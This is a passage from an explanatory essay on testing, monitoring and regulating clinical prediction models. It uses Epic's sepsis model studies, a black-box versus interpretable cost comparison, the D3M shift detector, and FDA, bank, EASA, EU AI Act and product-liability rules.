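Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that many hospitals don't test their predictive models on their own data. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their patient records. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that hospitals that bought models from their records supplier were less likely to report local testing.

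Use has grown since then. The US government's health-technology office, ASTP (2025), reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of them evaluated models for accuracy, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital counted as testing its models can therefore still run several it has never checked.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the old formula, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all tuned it locally. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

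| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Septic patients left out because the model had no usable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version of Epic's model had AUCs ranging from 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, and the new version did better at every site. This supports Alex John London's view that a hospital shouldn't prefer a model just because its formula is simpler. But the improvement may not have come from the added complexity, because Epic had also corrected problems with the old version's method and the hospitals had tuned the new one.

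A hospital can't copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, by Epic's count. Another 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the new one.

### One model, several accuracy figures

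Even an honest local test can give very different results depending on how staff set it up. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, with its scores hidden from clinicians, and compared the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, and the number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

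The choice of patients mattered even more. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and so few of those patients had sepsis that even a weak model can rank them correctly. The definition that gave an AUC of 0.89 overall gave only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are the ones ward nurses have to watch.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar problem at three hospitals near Boston, using a version of the model without local tuning. The usual evaluation method takes one score per patient: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The model's AUC was 0.86 by this method. But patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which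 gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

Tuttle and colleagues also went through the stays hour by hour, checking whether a high recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. They then simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, muting them for eight hours after each one, and the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert may have muted a later correct one. In practice the loss may be smaller, since a nurse who responded to the first alert may still be watching the patient. Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, but a hospital that follows this advice should still test the model with muting as well as without it.

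To calculate R(f, U), a hospital must decide what counts as an error and which distributions U contains. Two people who agree on U can still report 0.86 and 0.62 for the same software if they define errors differently. Neither figure shows whether alerts save lives, which Wong and colleagues didn't measure.

### A simple cost comparison

An institution choosing between a black box and an inherently interpretable model can compare the errors it expects over a year:

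yearly error = base error + (chance of a harmful shift) × (share of the year before anyone notices) × (added error)

Suppose that in normal conditions the black box is wrong in 4% of cases and the interpretable model in 5%. Each has a 20% chance of undergoing a harmful shift at the start of the year. If that happens, the black box's error rate rises by 15 percentage points until staff notice the failure, which takes six months. The interpretable model's error rate rises by 10 points until they notice, which takes three months.

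- Black box: 4% + 0.2 × 0.5 × 15% = 5.5%
- Interpretable model: 5% + 0.2 × 0.25 × 10% = 5.5%

These figures are invented, and small changes to them decide the choice.

| Assumption changed | Black box | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Staff notice the black box's failure in a tenth of a year | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Staff notice either failure in a tenth of a year | 4.3% | 5.2% |
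| Nobody notices either failure all year | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Chance of a harmful shift is 10% | 4.75% | 5.25% |
| Chance of a harmful shift is 40% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Both models have a base error of 4% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

With the original error rates and a 20% chance of a shift, the interpretable model makes fewer errors only if staff notice its failures sooner than they would notice the black box's. If they take equally long with both models, the black box makes fewer errors, or the same number if the failure lasts all year. There isn't much evidence that readability speeds up detection in daily use. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake. An engineer who reads a model before launch may do better, as Lee's supply-chain study suggests, but then the benefit comes from avoiding the shift or preparing for it.

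Better monitoring may be worth more than a readable model if the black box is more accurate. There is no reason to accept the black box's extra risk without that advantage, so an institution should measure the accuracy gap on its own cases before assuming that one does or doesn't exist.

How quickly an institution can notice that a model is failing depends largely on how soon it learns the outcomes. A hospital learns within days whether a patient developed sepsis, so it can realistically notice a failure in about five weeks. A breast-screening service or a lender may have to wait two years.

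The formula also treats a missed case of sepsis and a false alarm as equally bad, and it doesn't show whether the errors fall on one group of patients. It doesn't cover a model that performs poorly from the first day either, as Epic's did at Michigan. Monitoring for change won't catch that problem because the model's performance stays the same.

### Practices that can stand in for explanation

Local validation can identify a model that was inadequate from the start for the site where it will be used. The safest method is to run the model on current patients without showing staff the alerts, as Mass General Brigham did. Once staff can see the alerts, the test becomes less trustworthy. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires a doctor to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make the model's prediction appear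 correct. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that this effect was small.

After deploying a model, a hospital can keep recalculating its accuracy as outcomes become known. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their five-and-a-half-month study and found no decline. That is a short period, and it may not have included a change of laboratory equipment or a new disease.

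Institutions can avoid using a model on cases it can't handle. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. The remaining scores are more reliable, but at Michigan 30% of septic patients met the definition before the model had a usable score. Staff have to find those patients without the model's help, and a nurse who has come to rely on alerts may think a patient is fine because there hasn't been one.

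Institutions can fall back on people only if those people can still do the job. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals couldn't switch off their alerts for the study because patient care depended on them. A hospital that can't suspend a model for a test may also struggle to suspend it when it fails. It could prepare by scheduling periods without the model and checking how staff perform, while keeping enough people on duty to do the work.

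### Alarms that don't need outcomes

When outcomes are slow to arrive, an institution would like an alarm that relies only on incoming cases. Ordinary shift detectors also react to harmless changes, as they did in Lee's study. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method designed to react only to harmful ones.

The idea is that models which tie on the original data will disagree more about cases those data didn't prepare them for. D3M works in three steps:

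1. Train a neural network whose last layer represents a range of plausible final layers instead of a single one. The average over that range is the model people use.
2. Take many batches of held-back cases from the original setting. For each batch, draw a number of alternative versions of the predictions and record the largest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the model. These records show how much disagreement is normal.
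3. Do the same with a batch of new cases, and raise the alarm if the disagreement is above, say, 95% of the recorded values.

Written out, the quantity in steps 2 and 3 is

φ = max over k of (share of cases where version k disagrees with the model)

The method does not require the true answers for new cases or continued access to the training data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift, it detects harmful changes and resists false alarms from harmless ones. They tested it on heart-disease records, photographs, tumour slides and records from general hospital wards, and report few false alarms and detection rates competitive with those of older methods.

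In a pure concept shift, however, such as when a hospital stops sending asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care, the inputs look the same as before. Every version of the model then makes the same predictions, so φ can't rise. No method that uses only the inputs and the model's predictions can detect this kind of change.

With the threshold at 95%, a hospital that checks one model every week should expect two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6) even if nothing changes, and a hospital that checks 20 models should expect about one a week. D3M needs a neural network trained in a particular way, so a hospital couldn't simply add it to Epic's decision trees. For now, hospitals can best use such an alarm to decide when staff should collect outcomes early, for example by having a doctor review 50 recent cases.

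### What regulators ask for

None of the main regulatory schemes requires a full mechanistic explanation, but each asks for some account of the model alongside test results.

| Scheme | Where performance evidence counts most | What people must be able to understand | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), medical devices | Authorising a device and its planned updates | The basis of a recommendation, if the software is to escape device rules | In force |
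| US bank guidance | Comparing outputs with outcomes, and monitoring | The model's design, assumptions and data | In use since April 2026, but not enforceable |
| European aviation | Showing that the model works throughout its declared operating conditions | Intended function, limits and outputs, as far as the context requires | Proposals |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Accuracy and robustness | Enough to interpret the output and oversee the system | Law, but with the main duties postponed |

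The FDA mostly judges a diagnostic model by its performance in tests, and has no general rule that the model must be interpretable. Since 2022, American law has also let manufacturers get advance approval of a plan for future changes. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their possible risks. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This addresses the problem that Transpara's update raised after the MASAI trial, but only if the plan's tests would reveal a harmful difference between versions.

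Explanation also affects which software the FDA regulates as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. The law in effect lets some developers offer reasons in place of performance evidence, which is the reverse of substituting performance for explanation. Given the experiments on over-reliance, however, doctors who can review a model's reasons may still accept its mistakes.

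In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models for American banks. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should assess whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. Where reviewing the theory behind a model isn't practical, a bank can use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" instead. Benchmarking tests performance, so the agencies let performance substitute for explanation to some extent even in reviewing a model's design. It is a weak substitute if both models learned from the same records, because they may share a shortcut and agree for that reason.

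Google, which sells AI services to banks, has argued that testing outcomes should be the primary way to satisfy bank regulators. The regulators haven't gone that far, but they have made their model risk guidance optional, as the OCC, which supervises national banks, confirms in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents, on which the regulators plan to ask for information. It also concerns the bank's own financial risk, while the duty to give refused applicants reasons comes from separate law.

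Aviation regulators start from a stricter tradition, in which developers of conventional aircraft software write down what it must do and trace each requirement through the design. This doesn't work well for a neural network, because nobody writes the rules it learns. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed "learning assurance", which moves the scrutiny to the training data, the learning process and tests of whether the trained model generalises. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA hoped this would open the black box "as much as practicable".

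In a conference paper, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, including in abnormal and borderline conditions. This domain is close to U in R(f, U). EASA also wants developers to state what the system should not do. Explanations have to be "fit for the safety and operational context", so a pilot and an engineer may need different ones. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its results, but it does need qualification if unchecked results affect safety.

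These requirements aren't final. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first part of a two-stage plan. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends to advanced automation, where a person might not be present during the operation, and took comments until August. With such a system, there may be nobody to read an explanation in time to act on it. Institutions then have to rely more on evidence from testing, and explanations are mainly useful to engineers and investigators.

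The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to both perform reliably and produce interpretable output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Under Article 13, people who use the system must be able to interpret its output, and its instructions must state its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Information that helps explain individual outputs is required only "where applicable". Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand its limits, guard against over-relying on it, and override or stop it.

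A developer could probably satisfy Articles 13 and 14 with a black box, good documentation and a tested display. Even high test scores wouldn't be enough alone, because the articles concern what users can understand and do. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Aviation follows a separate route, in which EASA turns the Act's requirements into its own rules.

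### Vendor secrecy and liability

Secrecy is a greater obstacle to inspecting a model than to testing it. Michigan Medicine didn't need Epic's formula to measure an AUC of 0.63, only the scores, the patients' outcomes and the freedom to publish what it found. A buyer can ask for all of these in a contract, along with the list of inputs, the definition of the outcome, the sources of the training data, and notice before each update. Epic's customers can now read full details of how the company developed the second version, according to Dutta and colleagues.

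Bank regulators accept that a supplier may withhold its code and data. They still expect a bank to check a purchased model's results and to understand its design, development data and performance, which takes more than knowing the supplier's accuracy figure.

Liability law may push suppliers towards disclosure. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who makes a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the product's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that can't explain a prediction then has to rebut the presumption some other way, perhaps with records of testing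 and monitoring. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial loss, so a borrower wrongly refused a loan would have no claim under it.

A hospital faces its own legal risk, though patients who sue generally have to show that its staff or managers took too little care. Since the Michigan study appeared in 2021, a hospital that relies on Epic's original model without testing it would find it harder to argue that nobody could have known about the model's weaknesses. An on-screen explanation probably wouldn't help much if the hospital had never checked how often the alerts were right.
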